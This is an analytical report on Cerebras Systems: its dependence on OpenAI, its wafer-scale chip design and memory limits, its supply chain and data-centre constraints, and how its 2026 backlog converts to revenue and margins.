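Feldman responds to concerns about concentration by saying that a supplier wins its next customer by serving one very large customer well. The order of events fits this, since G42 came first, then OpenAI, AWS and Microsoft. Running machines for G42 gave Cerebras experience with large installations, which a customer of OpenAI's size would want to see. But according to The American Bazaar, a test with OpenAI's own models got the 2025 talks going. A supplier can also serve its main customer well and still suffer when that customer changes its plans. G42 spent about $247 million with Cerebras in 2024 and half that in 2025, and without MBZUAI's orders Cerebras's total revenue would have fallen.

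Management expects OpenAI's share to fall as other customers grow. But its share of revenue will almost certainly rise first, because OpenAI's capacity is only now coming into service and the contract is far larger than anything Cerebras has delivered.

OpenAI's share of the backlog is likely to fall slowly. Its $20 billion was about 77% of the $26.1 billion that Cerebras reported in November, and other customers accounted for the remaining $6 billion or so. For OpenAI's share to drop to half while its own balance stayed the same, the other customers' orders would have to grow by another $14 billion. Cerebras added about $0.9 billion of net new contracts in the third quarter. At that pace it would need almost four years, even if every new contract came from other customers and Cerebras delivered none of their orders in the meantime. Deliveries to OpenAI or a few very large contracts with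 other customers would shorten that time. If OpenAI takes up its option on the extra 1,250 megawatts, however, its share will rise to about 90%.

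## Whether the chips can be made

OpenAI's 750 megawatts could power as many as 30,000 of Cerebras's wafer-sized processors, since each draws about 25 kilowatts. The real number will be lower because pumps and ordinary servers share the power, but Cerebras has never built machines on anything like this scale. Its unusual design avoids several of the industry's scarcest parts but needs others that suppliers make only for Cerebras.

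### Why manufacturers cut wafers into chips

A chip factory builds processors in layers, printing the circuits of each layer by shining light through a patterned plate called a mask. The printing machine can cover at most 858 square millimetres at a time, according to SemiAnalysis, so it repeats the pattern across the wafer and leaves narrow blank strips between the copies. The factory then cuts along the strips to separate the chips.

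Cutting a wafer into chips also limits the damage from manufacturing flaws. If 100 flaws land at random on a wafer that holds 84 chips, about 25 chips will have none. The manufacturer can sell those, plus any damaged ones that still work with the faulty parts switched off. If the whole wafer were one ordinary processor, a single flaw in the wrong place could ruin it, and almost no wafers would be flawless.

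Cerebras prints 84 identical patterns in a grid of 12 by 7, but runs wires across the strips where other companies would cut them apart. The result is a square of silicon about 21.5 centimetres on each side. To cope with flaws, Cerebras divides it into 970,000 cores, the units that do the calculations, and needs only 900,000 of them to work. In the example above, the 100 flaws would disable roughly 100 cores, far fewer than the 70,000 spares.

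The wiring still has to go around the dead cores, so Cerebras pays for a custom set of masks for the upper wiring layers of each batch of wafers. This works because wafers are more alike within a batch than between batches. SemiAnalysis estimates that nearly every wafer ends up good enough for a finished machine, whereas makers of other very large processors typically get well under half of their chips to work. Flaws are therefore unlikely to delay Cerebras's deliveries, although the extra masks add significantly to the cost of each wafer.

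### Why memory on the wafer makes answers fast

SRAM takes up half of the wafer's area. The cores can read from it at 21 petabytes (21 million gigabytes) per second, so they could read all 44 gigabytes in about two microseconds.

Cerebras's wafer can read 44 gigabytes of weights in two microseconds. With memory a thousand times slower, reading them for each token would take two milliseconds, which would limit each user to about 500 tokens per second however fast the chip could calculate. SemiAnalysis says the wafer's memory is thousands of times faster than HBM, the stacked memory beside most AI processors. A two-microsecond read would allow half a million tokens per second, but Cerebras's machines are far slower than that because calculating and moving data also take time. They run GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small OpenAI programming model, at up to 2,000 tokens per second.

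Memory this fast has less capacity. One stack of current HBM holds 36 gigabytes, nearly as much as Cerebras's entire wafer, and a leading GPU package has eight stacks.

### How many wafers one model needs

Large models do not fit on one wafer. If a model has a trillion weights and stores each in one byte, the weights fill 1,000 gigabytes:

1,000 GB ÷ 44 GB per wafer ≈ 22.7, so 23 wafers

Developers can store weights with fewer bits to save space, usually with some loss of accuracy. The table shows the minimum number of wafers needed for models of different sizes.

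| Number of weights | Two bytes each | One byte each | Half a byte each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 4 wafers | 2 | 1 |
| 120 billion | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 355 billion | 17 | 9 | 5 |
| 1 trillion | 46 | 23 | 12 |

Cerebras spreads Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights, over four wafers. Many of the largest models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. This reduces how much the processor reads, but the wafers must still store every weight because the next token may need different ones.

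These minimums leave out working memory. While a model handles a request, it stores intermediate results for each token so far to avoid calculating them again. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the length of the text and the number of users. SemiAnalysis collected about 432,000 requests from popular AI programming tools and found that a typical one contained about 96,000 tokens of input. At that time, May 2026, Cerebras's public service accepted at most 128,000.

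Adding wafers helps less than adding GPUs would, because the connections between wafers are slow. Each wafer can exchange 150 gigabytes per second with outside hardware, a sixth of what one Nvidia Blackwell GPU can exchange with neighbouring GPUs. This is hard to fix because all 84 patterns on the wafer must be identical. Adding connections at the edge would also put useless ones in the middle, where they would take space from cores and memory.

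Cerebras works around the slow connections by giving each wafer a few of the model's layers, the successive steps of its calculation, so that only small intermediate results have to travel between wafers. In the 23-wafer example, every token passes through all 23 wafers, and each crossing adds a delay. To keep all the wafers busy, Cerebras also has to work on at least 23 groups of requests at once, and each group's KV cache takes up scarce SRAM. SemiAnalysis points out that this undermines the main reason for using a wafer, which is to serve a few users very quickly.

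Memory is therefore expensive on Cerebras's machines. SemiAnalysis calculates that 24 of them cost as much as five racks of Nvidia's GB300 processors. The racks would hold about 100,000 gigabytes of HBM, roughly 95 times the SRAM on the 24 wafers. The GPUs could serve far more people at once, so Cerebras's machines make sense only for customers who will pay extra for speed.

In May, SemiAnalysis doubted that Cerebras could serve large models economically. The biggest model in regular production on Cerebras's public service had 120 billion weights, and the service had never offered DeepSeek V3 or Kimi K2, two of the most popular open models of 2025. Cerebras has since begun running GPT-5.6 Sol, which it calls a frontier model, at 750 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis had expected OpenAI to get less than 1,000 tokens per second from any model with more than a trillion weights and a very long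 context window, so Sol's speed is consistent with a model of that size. The launch shows that Cerebras's machines can run OpenAI's stronger models, but whether they can do so economically depends on how many wafers each copy needs and how many users share it.

### What OpenAI's order consumes

OpenAI is buying megawatts, so a bigger model reduces the number of copies it can run rather than increasing the number of wafers in its order. With 30,000 wafers, OpenAI could run about 1,300 copies of the trillion-weight model in the example, or half as many if the weights took two bytes each.

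Delivering 30,000 wafers over three years would mean about 830 a month. SemiAnalysis puts the basic price of a wafer at around $20,000, so all of them would cost about $600 million, or 3% of the $20 billion contract. The machines cost much more than the wafers. SemiAnalysis estimates that the parts for a CS-3, the current machine, and its supporting server together cost $450,000. At that price, the parts would cost $13.5 billion for 30,000 machines and $9 billion for 20,000.

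Doubling the price of wafers would raise the cost of a Cerebras machine by less than 5%, so the company could afford a large increase. It should also need fewer wafers to reach the 750 megawatts as it moves to its next machine, the CS-4, which runs the same wafer at higher power.

### The shortages Cerebras avoids

In August, Cerebras told investors that HBM, CoWoS packaging and 3-nanometre production were all in short supply, and that it used none of them. CoWoS is the process by which TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, joins a processor to its HBM. A GPU company cannot ship finished processors without both the memory and the packaging. Cerebras needs neither because it keeps its weights in SRAM.

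TSMC makes Cerebras's wafers with its 5-nanometre process, which is older than its 3-nanometre one. These names label generations of technology and no longer correspond to the size of any part of the chip. Cerebras loses less than most companies by staying with the older process, because SRAM, the memory on its wafers, has almost stopped shrinking. Each new Cerebras wafer used a newer process than the one before, but SRAM capacity rose from 18 gigabytes on the first to 40 on the second and only 44 on the third. The most common version of TSMC's 3-nanometre process does not shrink SRAM at all.

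This keeps Cerebras out of the queue for the newest factories, but it also means that waiting for a better process won't add much memory. Each wafer will hold about the same amount while models and the texts they process get larger. Cerebras is exploring bonding a second wafer, made of DRAM, on top of the first. DRAM is the type of memory used in HBM and in ordinary servers. SemiAnalysis has doubts about whether and when this will work. If it does, Cerebras will need more DRAM and a difficult form of packaging, and will be less protected from shortages than it is now.

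Cerebras may never have to wait for HBM, but demand for AI memory already raises its costs. Each CS-3 comes with a server containing six terabytes of DDR5, ordinary server memory, which stores KV caches that don't fit on the wafer. SemiAnalysis raised its estimate of the parts cost for a machine and its server from $350,000 to $450,000 because memory prices had gone up. The $100,000 increase is five times the basic price of the wafer.

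### The parts Cerebras still needs

TSMC makes all of Cerebras's wafers. In August, Cerebras said it had secured the supply "needed for continued growth", but did not say how many wafers that covered or for how long. SemiAnalysis gives the claim some outside support, as it expects Cerebras's production at TSMC to rise substantially each quarter through 2026. Cerebras could not easily switch manufacturers. Another factory would have to learn to wire a whole wafer together and change its masks for every batch, and Cerebras would have to adapt the design to that factory's process.

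Getting power into the wafer is difficult because it runs at about one volt, so supplying 25 kilowatts takes a current of around 25,000 amperes. Cerebras spreads this current over 84 custom modules from Vicor, an American maker of power electronics, with one behind each of the wafer's 84 patterns. SemiAnalysis believes that Vicor's parts cost almost as much per machine as the wafer. Up to 30,000 machines would need about 2.5 million modules, and Cerebras cannot substitute standard ones if Vicor falls behind.

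The cooling is also custom. Silicon and the circuit board beneath it expand by different amounts when heated, and across a whole wafer the difference is large enough to crack a conventional package, so Cerebras had to develop its own cold plate, a flexible connector and the tools to assemble them. Each CS-3 needs about 100 litres of coolant a minute, which per kilowatt is roughly three times the flow of Nvidia's standard design. It therefore needs larger pumps and pipes outside the machine, and colder water, which makes some data centres harder to use. SemiAnalysis expects the CS-4's flow per kilowatt to be close to Nvidia's standard.

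Cerebras was more cautious about these suppliers than about TSMC, saying it had "secured" wafers but was "well positioned" with the makers of other components. The difference may just be loose wording in a press release. But Cerebras can't ship a machine without a power module any more than it can without a wafer, and it has fewer suppliers to choose from for custom parts than most computer makers have for standard ones.

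Accounts of who assembles the machines differ. In May, SemiAnalysis wrote that Cerebras did its own assembly and packaging, without a contract manufacturer. In July, Flex (2026), a contract manufacturer with a plant in Milpitas, California, announced it was expanding an existing partnership to build the CS-3. In August, Cerebras added that it had new production lines at Flex and two other contractors, Sanmina and Rocket EMS. Cerebras may be doing the delicate work of mounting the wafer itself while contractors build the rest. If so, its own workshop could still limit output, no matter how many lines the contractors add.

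### How far the tenfold expansion had come

In July, Feldman planned to scale up manufacturing eight to tenfold, according to SiliconANGLE. By August, Cerebras was promising a more than tenfold increase during 2026. Evertiq's *Flex and Cerebras scale AI supercomputer production in California* (2026) gives a smaller expected increase, about sevenfold, for Flex's production at the Milpitas plant.

Capacity is the number of machines the factories could build if every part arrived on time, so a tenfold rise in capacity may not raise output tenfold. Cerebras also gave the increase as a multiple, not a number of machines, which makes it hard to compare with OpenAI's 750 megawatts.

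Revenue gives an estimate of how much Cerebras would need to increase production. The company took in about $904 million from 2022 to 2025, or 1.8 times its revenue for 2025 alone. If the number of machines grew in line with revenue, by the end of 2025 Cerebras had built almost two years' worth at that year's pace. SemiAnalysis expects it to ship about ten times its past total by 2028, which would require an average of six times the 2025 pace over three years. A tenfold increase would therefore be enough, even with a slow first year, if most of it was in place by early 2027. The estimate is crude because revenue includes cloud services, which earn money from the same machine for years.

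By November there were signs of progress but no proof of a tenfold increase. 24/7 Wall St. reported that the CS-4 was approaching full production, but its summary of the quarterly filing gave no new figure for manufacturing capacity. Cerebras forecast core revenue of $310 million to $330 million for the fourth quarter, up from $230.9 million in the third. A rise of 34% to 43% in three months suggests that many more machines were entering service. That is far from tenfold, but revenue would lag behind production because Cerebras earns nothing from a cloud machine until it has installed it in a building with power.

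Switching from the CS-3 to the CS-4 adds some risk. The CS-4 uses the same wafer, so TSMC can carry on as before, but its power and cooling parts must handle more power. Contractors that have just set up lines for the CS-3 will have to adapt them while output is supposed to be growing fastest. Cerebras plans to preview another machine, the CS-5, in early summer 2027.

Feldman sounded confident about supply in November. Wheatley reported that he told analysts long waits and higher prices for GPUs gave Cerebras an opening to sell more hardware. That opening exists only if Cerebras can deliver sooner than its rivals. Wheatley infers that Cerebras can do so, at least for smaller customers, because OpenAI accounts for so much of the backlog.

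The sales figures do not yet show many buyers switching. Hardware revenue was $68.9 million in the third quarter, down 29% from a year earlier. Customer warrants exaggerate the fall because Cerebras deducts them from revenue. But even if the quarter's entire $36.4 million deduction came from hardware, hardware sales before the deduction would have grown by only 9%. Buyers may not have wanted more machines, or Cerebras may have kept most of its output for its own cloud, which would mean that machines were still scarce.

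### Sharing the work with other processors

Cerebras can also get more from each wafer through disaggregated inference, which uses a different kind of processor for each of the two stages of a request, so the wafer does only part of the work. In the first stage, the model reads the prompt. It can process thousands of tokens together and use each weight it fetches from memory many times, so the speed depends mainly on how fast the processor calculates. In the second stage, the model writes the answer one token at a time, so memory limits the speed.

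Cerebras's wafer is much better suited to writing answers than to reading prompts. It can do 15.6 quadrillion calculations per second at 16-bit precision, whereas one Nvidia Rubin GPU can do 35 quadrillion at the coarser 4-bit precision that SemiAnalysis says most inference is moving to. Cerebras advertises 125 quadrillion, but that figure assumes the wafer can skip seven of every eight calculations because they involve zeros. A wafer reading long prompts is therefore doing work that a much cheaper processor could do as well.

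In July, AMD (2026) announced a joint system in which its Helios racks of GPUs process the prompt and Cerebras's wafers generate the answer. The GPUs produce the KV cache for the prompt and send it to the wafers at 150 gigabytes per second, so each gigabyte takes about seven milliseconds. This delay is small for someone waiting for a long answer, but it matters more when an AI agent makes hundreds of short requests in a row.

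AMD and Cerebras expect their combined system to produce up to five times as many tokens per second per watt. The figure comes from modelling the two companies did in July with a trillion-parameter version of Kimi. They compared the combined system with wafers working alone at a similar speed per user, so the result doesn't show how the system compares with GPUs alone. A smaller model or shorter prompts could also give a different gain. In its August results, Cerebras shortened the claim to "up to 5x" throughput, without saying that the figure was modelled or that it was per watt.

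Even a twofold or threefold gain would be valuable to a company short of data-centre space, because it could serve more users with the same power. It would also reduce the need for wafers. If GPUs took half of OpenAI's 750 megawatts, the maximum number of wafers would fall from 30,000 to 15,000. But OpenAI would have to accept that mixture, and Cerebras would have to buy many GPUs.

Those GPUs use HBM, so the joint system is exposed to the memory shortage that the wafer avoids. AMD lists memory availability among the risks that could change its plans. Cerebras intends to install the Helios racks in its own data centres, so a delay at AMD would also delay service to Cerebras's customers. Cerebras had already announced this plan when it told investors in August that it did not use HBM. That statement is accurate for the wafer but not for the combined service, which Cerebras expected to have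 in production in the fourth quarter of 2026.

This dependence is limited because Cerebras's wafers can still do both stages themselves. If AMD delivered late, Cerebras could still sell inference as it does now, but it would get fewer tokens from each megawatt than it would with AMD's GPUs. A GPU shortage would hurt Cerebras most if it had already counted on the fivefold gain when setting prices or promising customers a volume of tokens.

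The service AWS is due to open on Bedrock in early 2027 will also use disaggregated inference. Cerebras expects the same fivefold gain there, although the published modelling covers only AMD's GPUs. If AWS uses Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, to process the prompts, the service will still need HBM, because Trainium stores the model's weights there, as SemiAnalysis notes. But Amazon would have to obtain the HBM, and it can buy on a scale that Cerebras cannot.

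## Whether there are data centres to put them in

While Cerebras was expanding its factories in 2026, it struggled to find buildings with enough power to run the machines. Dina reported that in June Feldman called it "a grand irony" that after everything Cerebras and Nvidia had invented, buildings "are the limiting factor". By November Cerebras was behind on the capacity it owed OpenAI, as it acknowledged in its quarterly filing (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Shouldn’t be allowed to talk in public’*). Cerebras has said the delays could continue into parts of 2027.

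A supplier short of chips can still send each week's output to whichever customer needs it most, but data-centre space comes in large blocks that can't be moved. If a 50-megawatt site opens six months late, up to 2,000 Cerebras machines have nowhere to run. Their parts alone cost about $900 million, by SemiAnalysis's estimate. At OpenAI's price, Cerebras also waits six months for the first $167 million to $222 million of revenue, while the machines age.

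Feldman blames data centres for the delay to OpenAI's capacity, and said in December that the industry was "mostly constrained by data centers at this minute". Cerebras's accounts don't show whether it had machines to spare. If it did, it could sell more of them to customers with their own data centres, but in June management expected hardware revenue to fall over the next few quarters. Converge Digest attributes the expected fall to Cerebras completing its existing hardware orders and sending more of its production to its own cloud. Inventories also halved in the first half of the year, to $32.7 million, but machines that Cerebras keeps for its cloud normally count as equipment, not inventory. Its property and equipment more than doubled in those six months, to $987 million, and could include machines waiting for a data centre.

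### Why the building comes first

As a cloud provider, Cerebras needs a working data centre before it can bill OpenAI. Sacra's *Cerebras secures multiyear OpenAI inference agreement* describes the company's move from selling a few $2 million systems to selling always-on computing.

Cerebras rents much of its space, so a developer does most of the early work. The developer needs a site where the grid can carry the load. The local utility studies the request for power and may have to build a substation or new power lines, which can take several years in areas where many large users are waiting. Developers can avoid some of that wait by generating power on site with gas turbines, but turbines are in short supply too. The developer also needs planning permission and usually environmental permits, such as those for backup generators. Residents have their best chance of stopping a project while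 these approvals are pending.

Construction commonly takes another year or two. Some stages can overlap. For example, a developer can order transformers before it has every permit if it accepts the risk of not needing them. Cerebras then has to fit out the halls with pumps and pipes, and a hall built for GPUs may need changes to suit the CS-3's cooling. Installing and testing the machines takes weeks or months, much less than the earlier stages, so the longest delays are likely to come from work that Cerebras does not control.

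A finished data centre may still have no electricity. Naveen Rao, chief executive of the chip start-up Unconventional AI, said on stage with Feldman in December that getting power on opening day was "not actually a given right now".

On the same stage, Feldman said he knew of no data-centre project that was running on time. He mentioned delays in the supply of turbines and switches, and projects in Wyoming that had run out of electricians and were flying them in from Denver. His claim covers only the projects he hears about, and a supplier that is behind schedule looks better if others are too. But CoreWeave had the same trouble a year earlier. SiliconANGLE reported in *CoreWeave’s stock wavers on data center delay and lower revenue forecast* (2025) that the company had disclosed an outside developer's delay at an important site and given a weak revenue forecast at the same time.

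Cerebras has to spend heavily before a site earns anything. In the first half of 2026 it paid $549 million for property and equipment, about three times as much as a year earlier and 2.6 times its cloud revenue for the period. After the IPO, lack of money was probably not what held it back that summer. At the end of June it had $8.6 billion in cash and short-term investments, and it had arranged to borrow up to $850 million more to speed up its data-centre acquisitions. But the parts for all of OpenAI's machines could cost $13.5 billion, and by November Feldman was evaluating ways to raise more money, Wheatley reported. Money could become the next limit once the buildings are ready.

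### The June earnings call

In June, on its first earnings call as a public company, Cerebras described the competition for data-centre capacity as a "dog fight". Management expected cloud revenue from OpenAI to come mostly towards the end of 2026, as new space opened.

Until then, Cerebras was renting back capacity it had already installed for an existing customer. Chief financial officer Bob Komin said this would lower the gross margin of the cloud and services business by 10 to 15 percentage points for the rest of the year, according to Quartz (2026). Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service.

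The second-quarter results fit his forecast. Excluding pass-through revenue, customer warrants and share-based pay, the cloud margin fell from about 53% in the first quarter to 42% in the second. On cloud revenue of $127.7 million, a loss of 10 to 15 percentage points of margin is $13 million to $19 million for the quarter. Cerebras was paying this to use machines it had built itself, though the amount is small compared with its $25 billion backlog.

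The leaseback is good evidence that Cerebras had more demand than it could serve, since few companies would accept such a cost for capacity they didn't need. It is weaker evidence that a shortage of buildings was the only problem, because Cerebras got back working machines as well as space and power. A company that was short of machines might have made the same deal.

### How far 600 megawatts goes

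In August, Cerebras announced that it had more than 600 megawatts of data-centre capacity "live and under contract for delivery by the end of 2027". It must supply OpenAI with 750 megawatts by the end of 2028. If Claw Times is right that Cerebras must install 250 megawatts a year, OpenAI is due 500 megawatts by the end of 2027. That would leave about 100 megawatts for all its other customers, provided every site opened on time.

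The 600 megawatts includes both buildings that were already running and ones that developers had only promised, and Cerebras did not say how much was in each group. Cloud revenue gives a rough estimate of how much was in use. In the second quarter it was about $511 million at an annual rate. At OpenAI's price of $6.7 million to $8.9 million per megawatt per year, that revenue would have come from between 57 and 77 megawatts.

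| Capacity | Megawatts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| In use for all cloud customers, second quarter of 2026 | 57–77 | Estimate from revenue |
| Due to OpenAI by the end of 2026 | 250 | Claw Times |
| Due to OpenAI by the end of 2027 | 500 | Claw Times |
| Live or contracted for delivery by the end of 2027 | More than 600 | Cerebras, August 2026 |
| Due to OpenAI by the end of 2028 | 750 | Contract |

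On this estimate, customers were using at most an eighth of the 600 megawatts. The share could be lower, because small customers who pay by the token probably pay more per megawatt than OpenAI does. Some additional space may have been live without earning revenue, but most of the 600 megawatts was not yet live.

The total may also overstate how much power reaches the computers. Cerebras did not say whether it counted all the electricity entering the buildings or only the part available to computers. If cooling and other equipment took a fifth of the total, 480 megawatts would remain, slightly less than OpenAI is due by the end of 2027.

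Cerebras's November forecast suggests how late it was. The company expected core revenue of no more than $330 million in the fourth quarter. Even if all of that came from the cloud, at the lower end of OpenAI's price range it would represent an average of about 200 megawatts across all customers, and OpenAI alone was due 250 megawatts by the end of December. Cerebras could finish closer to that target than the average implies, because sites that opened in the last weeks of the year would add little to the quarter's revenue. The estimate is still consistent with the company's admission that it was behind. That admission also means that Feldman's January assurance about capacity for OpenAI did not hold.

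Other customers also need data centre space. Cerebras signed cloud capacity agreements with the AI coding companies Cognition and Lovable before its August report, and later signed deals with Oracle and Microsoft. Feldman told analysts on 12 November that Cerebras and Microsoft had completed their agreement a month earlier, which was too late to count in the $26.1 billion if, as Wheatley reports, Cerebras measured that figure at the end of September. Unless Microsoft provides its own buildings, Cerebras will have to serve it from the same limited supply of space. AWS should put less pressure on that supply because it is installing Cerebras machines in its own data centres.

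Cerebras also said in August 2026 that its "pipeline" of data-centre opportunities, meaning sites it might lease or buy, had grown to gigawatts. If the deals went through, these sites would be more than enough for the last 250 megawatts of OpenAI's order. But a site not yet signed for by then would have little more than two years to open before the end of 2028, which is feasible for a building that already has a grid connection but much harder for an empty field.

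### Sites in France, Finland and Norway

Cerebras has data centres live or under contract in France, Finland and Norway, according to *Cerebras Systems Stock Shows Massive OpenAI Backlog And European Expansion Plans* (Raghunath, 2026). Raghunath gives no sizes or opening dates, so it is unclear how much of the 600 megawatts these sites provide.

The Nordic countries suit Cerebras's machines. Cold air makes it cheaper to produce the cool water that the CS-3 needs, and Norway generates most of its electricity from hydropower. France has a large supply of nuclear power. Sending a request from the United States to northern Europe and back adds roughly a tenth of a second, which hardly matters for a programming task that takes 40 seconds but would be more noticeable in a spoken conversation.

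Raghunath also points out that Europe, the Middle East and Africa accounted for $443.5 million of Cerebras's revenue, nearly double the American figure, and treats this as a sign that the company is more than "an OpenAI story". Cerebras earned about $438 million from its two Abu Dhabi customers in 2025, so most of the regional total probably comes from them, and it isn't evidence that the European sites are busy.

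Data-centre capacity in Finland may not replace capacity in Texas if a customer wants its data kept in the United States. In its quarterly report, Cerebras lists its ability to obtain capacity "in geographies and on the timelines we desire" among the expectations that may not come true.

### Why towns object

Feldman thinks fear of AI is turning American towns against data centres. He argues that when AI companies warn that their products could end all jobs or destroy humanity, people can direct their fear only at the buildings. He wants people to hear more about possible benefits, such as progress against cancer.

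Mullick (2026) notes in *Cerebras CEO pushes back on AI doomsday fears* that residents near proposed sites also worry about electricity use, demands on local infrastructure and the effects on their communities. These objections do not depend on any view of AI, and people could raise them about an aluminium smelter too. A site that uses as much power as a small city may require new lines and substations, and households can end up paying part of the cost through their bills.

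Feldman gives a second explanation that fits these complaints better. He told a technology conference in October that the industry had been poor at working with local communities, especially in the United States, and had done less to engage residents than oil and gas companies had. He contrasted American resistance with the efforts of Brazil, Canada, Finland, Norway and other countries to attract data centres. People in those countries can hear the same warnings about AI, so fear alone doesn't easily explain the difference. But the comparison is uneven, because a government can try to attract data centres that nearby residents don't want.

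Feldman's response to opposition is practical. Cerebras is due to rent a data centre in a small Texas town, and Feldman says he rang the mayor and offered to tell the developer not to build if the town didn't want it. The mayor replied that of course it did. Feldman then asked the developer to build a football field for the high school and pay the school's electricity bill for ten years. These benefits help a town that has to live with a large building but do nothing to calm fears about AI. The mayor's welcome also doesn't show what the neighbours thought.

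Local opposition probably matters more for the space Cerebras will need in 2028 and later than for the sites that were late in 2026. A developer normally needs its main permits before construction, so the sites closest to opening should already have had them. Feldman attributes the current delays mainly to shortages of equipment and electricians, which would remain even without local opposition.

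### How to tell that a site is slipping

The lease figures in Cerebras's accounts are a better guide to delays than its announcements of megawatts "under contract", because new signatures can raise that total while older sites fall behind. Under American accounting rules, a company generally adds a lease of more than a year to its balance sheet when the landlord makes the space available, not when the two sides sign. Cerebras's operating lease liabilities rose from $262 million to $569 million in the first half of 2026, which suggests that it took over a good deal of new space, although the total can also include offices and rented equipment. Companies must separately disclose significant leases that they have signed but that have not started. If the start dates for those leases get later from one quarterly report to the next, the landlords are running late.

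Pass-through revenue hints at how quickly OpenAI's sites are opening, because it includes OpenAI's reimbursements to Cerebras for rent and electricity there. It rose from $4.1 million in the first quarter to $14.5 million in the second. The difference between reported and core revenue implies about $16.3 million in the third, so growth slowed sharply. Cloud revenue growth also slowed, from 52% in the second quarter to about 13% in the third. Both slowdowns are consistent with few new sites having opened over the summer.

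Spending on machines can keep rising before a site has power. Depreciation, the accounting charge for equipment wearing out, normally starts only when the equipment is ready to use. If Cerebras's equipment total grows much faster than its depreciation and cloud revenue for several quarters, machines are probably sitting idle. A single quarter of this is weak evidence, because a fast-growing company always has some equipment that is not yet in use.

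Cerebras's revenue forecast is a poor warning sign of late data centres, because hardware sales, rented capacity or a cautious forecast can all mask a delay. In August, the company expected core revenue of $880 million to $890 million for 2026. Its results to September and its fourth-quarter forecast add up to between $942 million and $962 million, even though it was behind on OpenAI's capacity. The leaseback is a better sign. Cerebras described it as temporary and forecast its cost only for the rest of 2026, so if it is still renting those machines back well into 2027, the space that should have replaced them has probably not opened.

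## When the orders become revenue, and at what margin

In August 2026 Cerebras expected core revenue of $880 million to $890 million for the year. Core revenue is the company's own measure, which excludes the data-centre costs that Cerebras bills on to customers and adds back the accounting cost of customer warrants. At that pace the $25.4 billion backlog would have taken almost 29 years to fulfil. The contracts are far shorter, so Cerebras can fulfil them only by growing much larger within a few years.

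### How much would be left after 2027

Cerebras earned $401 million of core revenue in the first half of 2026, and its August forecast implied about $484 million for the second half. In the same press release, Cerebras said it planned to "more than triple revenue in 2027", or over $2.6 billion. Even if all of that came from the backlog, about $22 billion would remain for 2028 and later.

Cerebras raised its 2026 forecast in November and repeated its plan to triple revenue, according to Reuters' *Cerebras shares surge as profit surprise, forecast raise ease AI spending worries* (2026). The result is nearly the same with the newer figures, because new orders offset the higher sales.

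| | August figures | November figures |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining performance obligations (RPO) | $25.4 billion | $26.1 billion |
| Core revenue forecast for 2026 (midpoint) | $885 million | $950 million |
| RPO divided by that forecast | 28.7 | 27.5 |
| Core revenue still to come in 2026 | $484 million | $318 million |
| Revenue in 2027 if it triples | $2.66 billion | $2.85 billion |
| RPO left at the end of 2027, with no new orders | $22.3 billion | $22.9 billion |

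More than $22.9 billion of the backlog will probably remain, since some of the revenue in 2027 will come from customers outside it. On the August earnings call, which Zhitong Finance transcribed, the UBS analyst Timothy Arcuri guessed that AWS could bring in $1 billion or more in 2027. Feldman neither confirmed nor disputed the figure. The backlog included no AWS orders at the time of the call, so if Arcuri is right, nearly $24 billion of it would remain.

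The plan also looks modest beside the prospectus, in which Cerebras expected to recognise about $3.7 billion of its December 2025 backlog during 2026 and 2027. Its November plan was for about $3.8 billion of total revenue in those two years, which that backlog would almost cover if Cerebras delivered on schedule. The plan may simply be cautious. But Cerebras may instead expect to deliver some of OpenAI's capacity later than it had planned, with newer customers filling the gap. Its admission in November that it was behind makes this more likely.

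### "More than double" or "more than triple"

In Zhitong Finance's English version of the August call, Feldman and chief financial officer Bob Komin expect revenue to "more than double" in 2027 rather than triple, a difference of almost $900 million.

The figure "double" is a translation error. In *Cerebras电话会*, 杨's Chinese version of the call for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, Feldman expects core revenue to grow *by* more than two times (增长两倍以上). That means it would more than triple, but a translator who overlooks the "by" will write "double". Arcuri also referred twice to revenue more than tripling, and neither executive corrected him. Cerebras's English press release is the version to rely on.

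### What tripling would take

To earn $2.85 billion in 2027, Cerebras would have to grow by about 35% every quarter, from a forecast of about $320 million in the fourth quarter of 2026 to roughly $1.06 billion in the fourth quarter of 2027. Core revenue grew by only 10% in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Cerebras had so far only forecast growth of about 35%, not achieved it, and the forecast covered a single quarter.

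If all of Cerebras's 2027 revenue came from cloud customers paying OpenAI's price, the company would need an average of 320 to 425 megawatts in use that year, compared with about 200 at most in the fourth quarter of 2026. 24/7 Wall St. reports that by November Cerebras had secured 700 megawatts for delivery by the end of 2027. That is more than the average it would need, but sites that open late in 2027 will add little to that year's revenue.

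The next increase in revenue would be easier. The prospectus schedules about $10.6 billion for 2028 and 2029 combined, an average of $5.3 billion a year, and a company with revenue of $1.06 billion a quarter is already at $4.2 billion a year. If Cerebras falls short in 2027, the missing revenue is not necessarily lost, because a delay to a stage of OpenAI's contract moves the revenue to later years unless the delay is long enough to let OpenAI cancel.

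### From reported revenue to core revenue

For the second quarter of 2026, Cerebras reported revenue of $180.1 million under standard accounting rules and core revenue of $209.9 million:

$180.1 million − $14.5 million pass-through revenue + $44.3 million warrant cost = $209.9 million

Pass-through revenue carries almost no profit. Including it makes sales look larger and margins look thinner, but doesn't change the computing business itself.

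The warrants are harder to judge. Cerebras counts the shares it gives customers as a discount, so if a customer pays $100 in cash for computing and receives $20 worth of shares, Cerebras reports $80 of revenue. It records the discounts it has yet to deduct as an asset, which grew from $152 million to $1.13 billion in the first half of 2026, so warrants will hold down reported revenue for years.

Warrant costs can reverse the direction of a trend. Hardware revenue fell by 23% in the second quarter as reported, but rose by 17% on the core measure, which excludes $28.0 million of warrant costs charged against hardware. In the third quarter, it fell from a year earlier by 29% as reported and by 11% on the core measure, so warrants explain only part of the reported drop. Core hardware revenue that quarter was $86 million, according to *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026), a bulletin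 from the Chinese business news service 第一财经.

### Gross margin of 14% or 41%

The same adjustments, plus one for share-based pay, turn a gross margin of 14% into one of 41%.

| Second quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | $180.1 million | $25.6 million |
| Leave out pass-through revenue and costs | −$14.5 million | −$0.4 million |
| Add back warrant cost | +$44.3 million | +$44.3 million |
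| Add back share-based pay and related tax | | +$15.8 million |
| Core | $209.9 million | $85.2 million |

Warrants account for about three-quarters of the difference in gross profit. The argument for adding them back is that no cash leaves the company, and that their cost depends on what Cerebras's shares were worth when it granted them, not on what it spends to run a data centre. Core margin therefore better shows whether the operation is becoming more efficient.

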